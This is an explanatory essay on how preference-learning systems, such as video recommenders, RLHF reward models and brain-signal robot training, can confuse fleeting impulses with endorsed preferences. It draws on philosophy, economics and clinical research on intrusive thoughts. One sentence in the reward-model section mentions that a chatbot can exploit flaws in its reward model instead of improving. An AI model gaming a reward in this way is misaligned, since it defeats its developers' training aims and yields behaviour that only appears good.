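# Separating fleeting impulses from endorsed preferences in preference-learning systems

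## How preference learning can mistake an impulse for a value

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings, reports or bodily signals, so that a system can act on it. Video apps use it to choose the next clip. AI developers use it to train chatbots to give answers people prefer, and a few research groups have used it to steer robots with signals from an electrode cap. The evidence always concerns what somebody did, said or felt at one moment, but the designer needs to identify preferences that will last beyond it.

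People give in to temptations they regret by morning, scroll out of habit, and sometimes have thoughts that appal them. An impulse here is any thought, urge or pull that arises without deliberation, whether or not the person acts on it. An endorsed preference is one the person stands behind after considering it, though philosophers and economists disagree about what that requires. A system that cannot distinguish the two will sometimes satisfy an impulse instead of an endorsed preference. The first reason is the way it turns comparisons into scores.

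### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it hard to grade an answer from 0 to 100 and easy to say which of two answers is better, so developers collect much of their data as pairs. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a person asks two language models who the South African president is. One replies "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a reminder to check the latest news, and the person picks this second answer.

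To turn a pile of such picks into numbers, developers usually rely on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every option gets a score, s, and the probability of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, people should choose A 50% of the time. If A leads by 1, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change them. This is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only differences between scores. A high score means that an option beat its rivals in the data, but all of those rivals may have been poor.

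A reward model is a learned function that scores options by how much people are inferred to prefer them, including options that nobody has compared yet. To build one, developers often take a language model and replace its final layer with a component that outputs a single number. They adjust the network until the winners of recorded comparisons tend to score higher than the losers. They then train the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring answers, which means it can inherit errors in the scores. This training includes a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's original behavior, because a chatbot trained to score well can exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

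*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward model as an approximation to human preferences and distinguishes it from the true reward, which nobody observes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make preference judgments under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeler may reward a confident but wrong answer.

### One viewer, two scores

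Suppose someone enrolled in an online course opens a video app after midnight. On 100 occasions the app offers a choice between the next lesson and a run of short clips, and the viewer picks the clips 80 times. A preference model trained on these choices minimises a logistic loss, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains is equivalent to bringing the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the recorded choices. With only one pair of options, the model can match the 80% rate exactly by scoring the clips ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than the lesson.

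Now suppose someone asks the same viewer the next day, and the viewer would pick the clips 30% of the time. The difference becomes ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the course now outranks the clips, although only the time of asking has changed.

| Data behind the fit | Share picking clips | Score difference (clips minus course) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 late-night choices | 80% | +1.39 |
| 100 next-day answers | 30% | −0.85 |
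| Both sets together | 55% | +0.20 |
| 100 late-night choices, 10 next-day answers | 75% | +1.12 |

More data of the same kind would not help. With 100 late-night choices the standard error on the 1.39 is 0.25, and with 10,000 it is 0.025, but the result is still an estimate of what this person does after midnight. Combining choices from different times would not give a neutral measure either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a score fitted to many people's pooled comparisons depends on how the developers sampled them, and so does not recover a neutral "human preference". The same problem arises when pooling one person's choices from many moments. Since an app gathers most of its evidence while somebody is using it, the bottom row of the table is probably the realistic one.

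Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a person chooses, from stated preferences, which are inferred from what a person says they want. The example changes both the hour and the method, so a sceptic could attribute the different results to the method, because people can easily say they plan to take the course and then not take it.

In a field experiment reported in *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. The employees chose between fruit and junk food a week before delivery and could choose again on the day, so the method was the same and a real snack was at stake both times. Among those who had just eaten lunch on both occasions, 26% chose junk in advance and about 70% chose it on the day. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, junk's score relative to fruit rises from −1.05 to +0.85. Random variation would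 not produce this pattern, because 62% of the people in that group who had first chosen fruit switched to junk, while only 8% of those who had first chosen junk switched to fruit. Among people who were hungry on both occasions, however, 78% chose junk even a week ahead, so the score did not change sign.

This can happen even when nobody is confused. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) describe an investment that costs 4 units and returns 6 units one period later, for a person who gives everything beyond the present half weight. When both the cost and the return are in the future, the plan is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to that person. When the cost is due, it counts in full, and the same plan is worth −4 + 3 = −1. The late-night viewer's preference reverses in the same way, with the lesson as the investment. Beshears and colleagues list "myopic impulses", along with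 inattention and misinformation, among the things that pull behaviour away from a person's actual interests.

A preference-learning system cannot assume that the choice a person makes in advance, in a cooler moment, is the one they endorse. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2014) found the same kind of inconsistency among people ordering groceries for home delivery, and let them commit to their advance choices. About half did. The rest kept the option to change their minds, and an observer cannot tell from that alone whether they overestimated their willpower or simply wanted foods like crisps.

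### A thought that never becomes a choice

The late-night viewer acts on a temptation, a real desire that conflicts with another goal. In the second case, a new parent bathing their baby has an intrusive mental image of harming it. The parent is horrified, has no wish to harm the baby, and never does.

Psychologists call this an intrusive thought, and such thoughts are common among new parents. Clinicians call the thought ego-dystonic when it conflicts with the person's values or sense of self. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* treats recurrent thoughts of this kind as probable obsessional symptoms with a low risk to the infant when they distress the mother and she has no intent or desire to harm. *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression*, the protocol for a study of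 763 women in British Columbia, cites preliminary evidence that supports this view.

A record of the parent's choices would contain no trace of the thought, but a record of the parent's physical responses might. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked volunteers to carry out harmless pretend attacks, such as firing a disabled handgun at an experimenter or smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Before each attack, the volunteer held the prop and thought about the act for a minute. During the first of those minutes, before anyone had acted, a measure of blood-vessel constriction rose by about 90 units in people about to perform an attack, compared with about 30 in those about to watch one or do something innocuous. The researchers interpret the constriction as aversion.

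Their volunteers were contemplating an act on instruction, which is quite different from having an image come to mind uninvited. Bodily arousal also does not always track distress. *It's All Under Control*, a case-control study of people with obsessive-compulsive symptoms, describes a dissociation between the symptoms and the arousal. So the parent's pulse and skin may or may not react. If they do, the reaction is more likely to be recoil than attraction, but a sensor that measures only the strength of arousal will record both the same way.

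### How impulses get into the data

Preference-learning systems draw on behaviour, bodily signals and reports, and an impulse can enter through any of them.

Behavioural data can hide the difference between an impulse and a value because an action leaves the same record whatever motivated it. *FlexRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems based on language models, divides the time someone spends on a video by the video's length and uses the ratio as a proxy for interest. Someone who watches to the end because they cannot put the phone down produces the same ratio as someone who enjoys the video. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a formal model of the user in which deliberation determines whether they engage with a recommendation and impulse determines for how long. If people behave even roughly this way, watch time is an especially poor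 measure of their considered preferences.

Systems that learn from bodily signals can mistake impulses for preferences because the body reacts whether or not the person welcomes the reaction. For one of its datasets, *What Would You Click?* (2026) computes an "engagement index" from brain waves by dividing the power in a faster frequency band by the power in two slower ones. Within each video, it treats a stretch of at least two seconds with a high index as the "ground-truth highlight", the part the viewer supposedly cared about. *EduGage* (2026) records heart rate and skin conductance from people watching course videos, as possible signs of arousal and attention, and also asks them how engaged they were. Without such self-reports, sudden interest is hard to distinguish from sudden alarm.

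An involuntary response can still reflect a preference that the person endorses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm using error-related potentials, which are brain responses to a perceived mistake that can be measured at the scalp. The reward from the brain signal was one minus the decoded probability of such a response, so a 90% chance that the observer had registered an error gave a reward of 0.1. Kim replayed recordings from 12 people and combined this reward with signals from the task, such as collisions. The arm learned about as well as it did from a detailed hand-built reward, even though some of the decoders did little better than chance. People don't choose to have error-related potentials, but most observers would presumably endorse the preference expressed here, that the arm should keep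 clear of a cereal box.

Self-reports can capture an impulse when the question arrives while the person still feels it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video app that asks people how satisfied they are with the video they are watching, on about 0.5% of views to avoid annoying them. Someone who honestly answers "satisfied" at two in the morning may not endorse that choice the next day. Reports collected at more distance from the moment of viewing can be useful. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, found that ranking by stated preferences was a promising complement to ranking by engagement.

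### Two opposite errors

A standard model may infer that a smoker who is trying and failing to quit truly prefers smoking, an example given in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018). Such models allow for some human error by assuming that people sometimes choose the lower-scoring option by chance. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this random noise does not account for systematic departures from what is best for a person. In the case of the late-night viewer, a noise model would wrongly treat the 80 runs of clips as the preference and the 20 lessons as errors.

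The same error could be much worse for the new parent. An app that mistook arousal for interest might respond to a moment of horror by showing more of whatever was on the screen. An app that mistook arousal for intent might raise an alarm, and according to the Canadian guideline, many parents already hide these thoughts out of shame or fear of losing their child.

The opposite error is to discard a real preference as an impulse. The viewer would still choose clips 30% of the time the next day, so an app that removed them all would also override the viewer's daytime preferences. Lyngs and colleagues give this objection to a libertarian executive at an invented technology company, who says that people sometimes just want to indulge and that it is disrespectful to override a present desire in favor of an inferred ideal one. The character is partly comic, but his objection still holds. A rule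 that ignored every choice made after midnight would protect the student but misread the preferences of a nurse whose shift ends at 1 a.m.

In the parent's case, this error is dangerous in a different way. The guideline distinguishes the distressed parent from one who expresses intent to harm the infant or shows no distress at the thought. Clinicians call the undistressed kind of thought ego-syntonic, meaning that the person feels it fits their values or sense of self. A filter that dismissed every thought of harm as mental noise would miss the second parent. A system can recognise a wish as real without serving it, and here that recognition would be a reason for a person to intervene.

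Even a platform with very good data may be unable to tell which error it is making. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video apps, which recruited 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in 2022, the app boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, with at most one boosted clip per person. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and eight weeks after the boost ended it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. The mix of videos in the feed had also changed. Relative to their previous shares, games had risen by about 4% and books had fallen by about 2.4%, though both shares were small to begin with and education had hardly changed.

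Luo and colleagues conclude that the app had been underrating a "latent preference" for celebrity videos and related material, and that the campaign gave it the data to correct the mistake. But the new data came from people who were on their phones in the small hours and kept watching after a reminder to go to bed, and a system would also learn a temptation from data like this. The experiment measured hours, plays and shares of the feed, which would look the same whether the app had learned a preference or a temptation.

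## Deciding what counts as an endorsed preference

Endorsing a preference requires standing behind it, which could mean wanting to have the desire, believing that its object is worthwhile, or still approving of it a year later. A builder has to choose one of these definitions because they give different results for the late-night viewer's clips.

### Wanting a desire to win

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have or be rid of a first-order desire.

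Endorsing a desire requires what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which means wanting that desire to be the one that moves you to act. A second-order desire, which is merely wanting to have the desire, is not enough. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but has no wish to take it.

Frankfurt describes three addicts who all give in to the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. Another is delighted with it and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, a "wanton" in Frankfurt's terms, has no view about which of his desires he should act on. A log of their drug use would look the same for all three, but only the delighted addict endorses what he does.

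The viewer could resemble any of them. Someone who sets an alarm to stop scrolling and then ignores it is like the addict who hates his addiction. But plenty of people have probably never asked themselves whether they want to act on the urge to watch the next clip, so they have no second-order volition for a system to find. The new parent's case is simpler because the parent wants the image of harming the baby not to affect what they do.

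Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only one more desire. Suppose the viewer wants the clips, wants the desire to study to prevail, and also wishes they could stop treating every evening as a chance for self-improvement. A third-order desire might settle the matter, but a fourth could then challenge the third. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment applies at every higher order, so no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary because it ends the series without explaining what makes that desire especially the person's own.

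Frankfurt also concedes in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. His definition identifies the desire a person has sided with, whether or not they had a good reason.

### Valuing something, or finding it attractive

Watson thinks people usually decide what to do by asking which course of action is most worthwhile, not by first inspecting their desires. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

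Sometimes people desire a thing they do not value at all. Watson's example is close to the new parent's case: a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. Unlike the new parent, she desires the drowning for a moment, but Watson insists that she gives it no value, not even a small amount that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they desire, but they desire it more than they value it. The viewer is probably in this position, since the clips keep some of their appeal the next day.

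Watson separates the two situations by comparing two men who reject sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but accepts that he is giving something up. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no loss in giving them up. A builder could similarly ask viewers whether they would lose anything if the clips disappeared. If a viewer answers "a little", the app should show fewer clips but keep some.

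Watson requires that people judge what is worthwhile in a cool moment, because a desire can temporarily change their answer. This might happen to someone answering a satisfaction survey at two in the morning.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson has merely moved the regress from desires to values, because he gives no criteria for deciding whether the values themselves are rational. Watson's paper partly answers this by arguing that people can reject some of their values only by relying on others, so they can't reject them all at once. This explains why the questioning must stop somewhere, but it may still stop at bad values.

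Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, draws a different line because he wants to know which desires benefit a person when satisfied. People want something in a merely behavioural sense if they are disposed to try to get it, and in a stronger sense if it genuinely attracts them, meaning that it appeals to them and they tend to view it with pleasure or enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The man does this out of habit, without enthusiasm, and gains nothing from it.

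Some scrolling may be like this. But if the clips really appeal to the viewer, Heathwood would count watching them as a benefit, even if the viewer wished not to have the desire. He says the same of an addict who enjoys a drug with no bad side effects. He also describes a smoker who spends a month resisting intense cravings for the sake of his health. Abstaining doesn't appeal to the smoker, so in Heathwood's view the month itself goes badly for him, even though abstaining is sensible. Taking a course purely out of duty would likewise go badly for the viewer.

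A system that aimed at well-being in Heathwood's sense would sometimes override an endorsed preference. He describes someone who lets a friend have the last slice of pizza, craves it all evening and never regrets the choice. On his account, that person acted on an endorsed preference but against their own interest. Heathwood accepts that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but points out that a theory of welfare isn't true just because it relies on something easy to measure.

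### Asking for the reason behind a preference

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the difficulty comes from using rankings. When someone puts career above relationships, the ranking is the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which build in a view of what a value is and how values relate to each other, without deciding which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains the form of sentences but not their content.

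Existing approaches can be grouped into four kinds. The first accepts only criteria that are part of living well, which would exclude things people want merely as a means, such as wealth. The second requires a connection to real life, for instance that the person arrived at the value by grappling with moral situations. The third checks whether a consideration holds up across many contexts and points of view, as honesty tends to. The fourth requires each new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an error or omission.

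One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about a difficult choice and records what they pay attention to when making it. An interview with the viewer might show that they watch some clips because their sister sends them and the two enjoy talking about them, and the rest because they are too tired to put the phone down.

Thick models may exclude too much. Edelman and colleagues list tastes, fads and addictions among the signals a model should distinguish from values, but most of what people want from a video app is a matter of taste. Someone with an itchy nose would not call scratching it a value, but would still be annoyed by an assistant that refused to help. A builder could use a thick model to interpret conflicts between preferences without requiring every preference to qualify as a value. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as mostly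 theoretical so far, with few implementations.

### Judging from a later state

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat a person's preferences as something that changes during the interaction with an AI system, partly because of the system. They define "reflective endorsement" from the standpoint of the person at the end:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, including what the system did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed. θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time, T. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with that history, looking back from T. It is high if they would prefer that some readily available change had been made. A system's behavior is acceptable if J_refl stays within a tolerance, ε_refl, that the designer chooses.

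Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to calculate D_refl. Suppose, for illustration, that it is the score of the best available alternative minus the score of what the person actually did. In the viewer's next-day answers, the lesson scores 0.85 higher than the clips, so if T is the next day, a night of clips has a dissatisfaction of 0.85 and a night of study has none. If T is one in the morning, the clips have a dissatisfaction of 0 and the lesson has 1.39. With a tolerance of 0.5, the app should steer towards the lesson if T is the next day and towards the clips if T is one in the morning.

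The designer therefore has to choose a moment, and the formula does not help with the choice. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of at a single time. They also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, since a person might approve of an evening of clips only because months of such evenings had changed what they want.

### Two informal tests

People who discuss AI on internet forums have suggested simpler tests, such as asking whether the person would mind losing the desire. Someone who wants children would usually object to a machine that removed the wish instead of helping to fulfil it, but nobody minds losing an itch. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post about how brains and AI systems might acquire desires, draws a similar contrast. Its author would happily drift from preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but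 would be appalled to gradually stop loving their children.

The new parent would presumably be relieved to lose the intrusive image, and the viewer might be glad to lose the pull of the clips. But a person can be indifferent to losing their taste for an ice cream and still want the ice cream they like today. The test identifies the desires people want to keep, but a system should often satisfy other desires too.

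The other test is whether people say they want something beforehand and would still say afterwards that they had wanted it. The lesson passes if the viewer plans to take it and is glad to have done so, while the clips fail if the viewer regrets them. This test rules out many temptations, but it would also exclude a new hobby that someone had never thought to want and came to love. The answer given afterwards is also not independent evidence. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

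| Definition of endorsement, or rival to it | Clips after midnight | The parent's image of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting the desire to win (Frankfurt) | Only if the viewer wants the pull of the clips to prevail | No |
| Judging it worthwhile in a cool moment (Watson) | Probably, but less than the lesson | No |
| Finding it attractive (Heathwood, on well-being) | Yes if the clips appeal, even to a viewer who wishes they did not | No |
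| Having a suitable reason (Edelman and colleagues) | Depends on why the viewer watches | No |
| Approving from a later state (Kanwal and Tran) | Depends on the date | No, if a system acted on it |
| Minding the loss of the desire | Probably not | No |
| Wanting it before and after | No, if the viewer regrets it | No |

All seven rows rule out the parent's image, so the only difficulty there is measurement. For the clips, the builder would still have to pick a row to settle the matter, even with perfect measurement.

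### When the disowned impulse is the better one

When an impulse conflicts with a considered judgement, the judgement should not always win. A well-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and after thinking it over he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he cannot do it, and he despises himself for being weak.

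Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, calls this "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, and Huck's is inverse because it leads him to do the right thing. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has spent weeks noticing that Jim talks, worries and jokes much as he does, and has come to see Jim as a person without ever putting the thought into words. She thinks his reluctance to betray Jim is a response to Jim's personhood, which is what makes the betrayal wrong, and not mere squeamishness.

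A preference-learning system that served Huck Finn's endorsed preference would have helped him turn Jim in. Frankfurt's definition gives this result because Huck wants his conscience to win. Watson's probably does too, since Huck has deliberated and sincerely believes that turning Jim in is right. Asking Huck afterwards would not help much, because he feels bad about protecting Jim but thinks he would have felt just as bad about giving him up.

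In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) replies that Arpaly's reading ignores the end of the novel. By then Jim is a captive again, and Huck could easily free him. Instead he goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer, who wants the escape to resemble an adventure story. The boys hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats and snakes. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. Even in the earlier episode, Huck sympathizes with the man who owns Jim's children and not with the children. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions, because the same assumptions shape their sympathies.

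Clarke makes a strong case that Huck's feelings are unreliable, but Arpaly's general point does not depend on one novel. She also describes a student who preaches selfishness, *Atlas Shrugged* in hand, but loses sleep helping his classmates. It is hard to believe that his stated principle is a better guide to what he cares about than his behaviour. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a popular family of views on which people need not endorse their true values, or even be aware of them. It argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about "real selves".

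That is also sensible advice for people building these systems. A system can record that the student's principles and habits conflict, and keep both so that he can reconsider, without having to decide which are the real him. Arpaly writes about moral praise, and her argument does not imply that software should act on people's impulses against their stated wishes.

### Desires that people disown because of stigma

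Clinicians' terms for owned and disowned impulses come from psychoanalysis. In a 1914 essay on narcissism, Sigmund Freud used the German *ichgerecht* for impulses that the ego could accept, and his English translators rendered it as "ego-syntonic". "Ego-dystonic" became the term for the opposite. Neither word indicates whether an impulse is good or harmful, but psychiatrists later built a diagnosis on the distinction, and its history shows the risk of treating disowned desires as errors.

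In 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. As a compromise, the association kept a category for people whose orientation troubled them. In 1980 the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, turned this category into "ego-dystonic homosexuality". The diagnosis applied to people who said their homosexual arousal was unwanted and persistently distressing, and who wanted heterosexual relationships but found them hard to start or maintain.

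The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987, when it revised the manual. It explained that the category had led some people to think homosexuality was itself a disorder, and that clinicians and researchers had rarely used it. It also observed that almost all gay people in the United States first went through a phase in which their homosexuality was ego-dystonic. Critics had asked why psychiatrists had no matching diagnosis for people distressed at being heterosexual.

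The World Health Organization took longer. ICD-10, the disease classification its member states approved in 1990, removed homosexuality but introduced "egodystonic sexual orientation", for people who wished their orientation were different and might seek treatment to change it. The diagnosis formally applied to heterosexuals too. A working group reviewing the category for the next edition found no evidence that it was clinically useful and recommended deleting it. The group noted that distress about sexual orientation can result from rejection and discrimination. Doctors could already diagnose depression or anxiety in a gay patient as they would in anyone else. ICD-11, which came into effect in 2022, has no such diagnosis.

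Several of the definitions would have led to the same mistake. A gay man in 1980 who was ashamed of his attraction to men and never wanted to act on it would match Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He might also welcome losing the desire. A dating app that relied on what he said he wanted would treat his attraction as noise and show him women.

Watson partly avoids this. He points out that an upbringing can leave people with aversions they do not agree with, and that these aversions can come with guilt and moral language. Someone may feel that divorce is wicked while seeing no justification for staying married, in which case the guilt should be discounted. But this does not help if the person has absorbed the stigma so thoroughly that they sincerely judge the desire to be wrong even when calm.

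Using a later standpoint works better here, since many people who once disowned their orientation came to accept it. But by that standard, a gay person's rejection of their own attraction would also count as endorsed if conversion therapy had made it permanent. Acceptance differs from indoctrination in how the person got there. Edelman and colleagues' fourth approach addresses this by checking whether the new view corrects an error in the old one. The belief that gay people are ill is factually wrong, and somebody who abandons it on learning this has improved their view by most standards.

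Still, a system should not overrule everyone who disowns a desire. Some people choose celibacy for religious reasons, understand what they are giving up, and keep to the choice for life. A builder can treat signs of shame or outside pressure as a reason to be less certain whether the person endorses the desire or the rejection of it, but should not infer from distress alone that the desire is the mistake.

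### Harmful desires that people embrace

Anorexia raises the reverse problem. Many people with anorexia experience the drive to lose weight as ego-syntonic, meaning consistent with their sense of self, for at least part of the illness. They regard self-control over food as an achievement and fear losing it. A person in this state would pass nearly every test in the table, because they can want the drive to guide what they do, describe thinness as central to a good life, object to having the desire removed, and say the same before and after losing weight.

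One reply is that starvation affects mood and thinking, so the person's judgement does not meet Watson's condition of a cool moment. This has some force, since Watson allows that the conditions in which a desire arises can distort judgement, as alcohol does. But the effects of starvation can last for months or years, and a builder who decides that none of that time counts as a "cool moment" is relying on a view about health, not just on the definition.

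Another reply is that the builder could ask the person after recovery, when many people do reject the desire. But a builder who chooses to ask then must already have decided that recovery is the better state. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a related difficulty, writing that their framework is underdetermined without further commitments about which changes in preference are improvements. They add that intervention may be necessary to preserve agency where existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction.

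It seems more honest to treat anorexia like the case of the parent who feels no distress at the thought of harming a child, and to decide whether a desire is endorsed separately from whether a system should serve it. An app can record that someone sincerely wants to lose more weight and still refuse to suggest a 500-calorie diet because it is dangerous. If builders instead redefine every dangerous desire as "not really" the person's own, they hide a judgement about harm inside a measurement of preference, where the person can't see or contest it.

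### What to write down before collecting data

Since the definitions give different answers, a team that picks one after seeing the data can choose whichever makes its product look best. It should therefore commit beforehand to whose judgement counts, when they make it, and what they know at the time.

For entertainment, the user is the obvious judge of which preferences they endorse. Other people may have a say in whether the system should act, as a clinician would if a parent expressed real intent to harm a child, but the clinician's assessment of danger is not evidence that the parent endorses the thought. The specification should also cover users who may have no view about which of their desires they endorse, like Frankfurt's wanton. A team that forces every user to answer yes or no will record endorsements that did not exist before it asked.

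The choice of time matters because existing methods already favour particular moments, usually implicitly. Kanwal and Tran, summarising earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, note that recommender systems tend to favour immediate engagement, while training on human feedback favours people's evaluations after an interaction. Refusing to choose a moment does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues considered a rule under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran expect that a system following this rule would often have to do nothing.

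The specification should name facts that people can know, rather than require that the person be fully informed. Edelman and colleagues ask what "full information" would include. In one version of Heathwood's smoker example, the man dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of his month without cigarettes. Had he known that he was about to die, he might have had no desire to quit. A fully informed version of him would perhaps endorse smoking, but that would not help a system advise a man who expects to live for decades. The specification should also fix how the facts are worded, because Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people's choice of medical treatment depended on whether they read about survival rates or the equivalent death rates.

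A usable specification for the late-night viewer might leave the decision to the viewer. The app would ask them between one and seven days later, at least two hours after they wake up, whatever shift they work, and again after three months. It would first show them what they watched, for how long, and what else was on offer. They would then say whether they would want more, less or about the same on a similar night, or answer "no view". If the two rounds of answers disagreed, the app would keep both and treat the preference as unsettled.

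## How psychologists tell unwanted thoughts and urges from wanted ones

The late-night viewer can say a few days later whether they would want more clips or fewer. Asking the new parent the same question about images of harming their baby would be absurd. Clinicians regularly have to judge whether such an image reflects any wish at all, and a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. Other psychologists have spent years asking people about everyday cravings, and their work helps with cases like the viewer's.

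### Intrusive thoughts, temptations and compulsions

Intrusive thoughts like the new parent's usually come with no wish to act on them. Clinicians call them obsessions when they recur and cause distress. *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression*, the protocol for the British Columbia study, states that clinical obsessions take up more time and cause more distress and impairment than ordinary intrusions.

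A temptation is something the person wants, but a desire only counts as one if it conflicts with their other goals. *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of wanting pie while on a diet. If the diet ends, the same desire for pie is no longer a temptation. A system therefore needs information about the person's other current goals to label a desire as a temptation.

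A compulsion is an act that someone repeats to relieve distress. *A Case of Postpartum Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder in a First-Time Father*, following the standard American diagnostic manual, counts mental acts as well as visible behaviour as compulsions. A new parent with OCD might ask their partner for reassurance twenty times a day, silently repeat a phrase, or stop bathing the baby.

Compulsions are especially hard to interpret for a system that learns from behaviour. A parent who searches every night for whether people act on such thoughts would look fascinated by the subject, and one who avoids bath time would look indifferent to it. Hofmann and colleagues' definition of desire does not exclude compulsions, because it covers anything a person associates with pleasure or relief from discomfort, and checking a lock for the tenth time brings relief. The person presumably endorses wanting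 a safe home but would gladly give up the tenth check.

| | Does the person want it? | Do they act on it? | Likely trace in an app's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive thought | No | Usually not | None, or a burst of arousal |
| Temptation | Yes, despite a conflicting goal | Sometimes | Clicks, plays, purchases |
| Compulsion | They want the relief more than the act | Often, and repeatedly | Repeated searches and checks, or avoidance |
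| Endorsed desire | Yes | When they can | Clicks, plays, purchases |

A person can have all of these in the same evening. The parent might have the image at bath time, search for reassurance at ten, and watch clips until one in the morning to distract themselves from it.

### Wanting something without enjoying it

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, has on behaviour, and "liking" is the pleasure of getting it. They studied rats that had lost almost all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if they hadn't been fed, but when sugar was put on their tongues, they made the same facial expressions of pleasure as healthy rats. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. In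 their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the brain respond more and more strongly to reminders of the drug, so the craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

For the viewer, this separates the pull of the next clip from the enjoyment of watching it, and both from the judgement that clips are a good use of the evening. The viewer could feel drawn to the clips, enjoy them, and still wish they had stopped at midnight. A record of plays mostly measures the pull, while a satisfaction survey shown during the clip mostly measures the enjoyment.

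### How common unwanted thoughts are

In 1978 the psychologists Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva asked 124 people who were not patients whether they had repetitive, unwanted, intrusive thoughts. According to a summary in *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* (Krans, de Bree and Moulds, 2015), 99 of them did and generally found the thoughts easy to dismiss.

Rachman and de Silva then collected such thoughts from patients and non-patients and asked people with clinical experience to guess which group each thought came from. The raters were fairly accurate with the non-patients' thoughts but did badly with the patients'. Krans and colleagues take this to mean that the content was much the same in both groups.

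The lopsided result also suggests that the raters tended to label thoughts "ordinary". Raters who gave that label to 80% of the thoughts at random would be right about 80% of the non-patients' thoughts and 20% of the patients', without being able to tell them apart. Either way, even trained people could not reliably identify a clinical obsession from its content. But the raters were sorting unwanted thoughts from other unwanted thoughts, so their difficulty does not show that content is useless for telling an intrusion from a wish.

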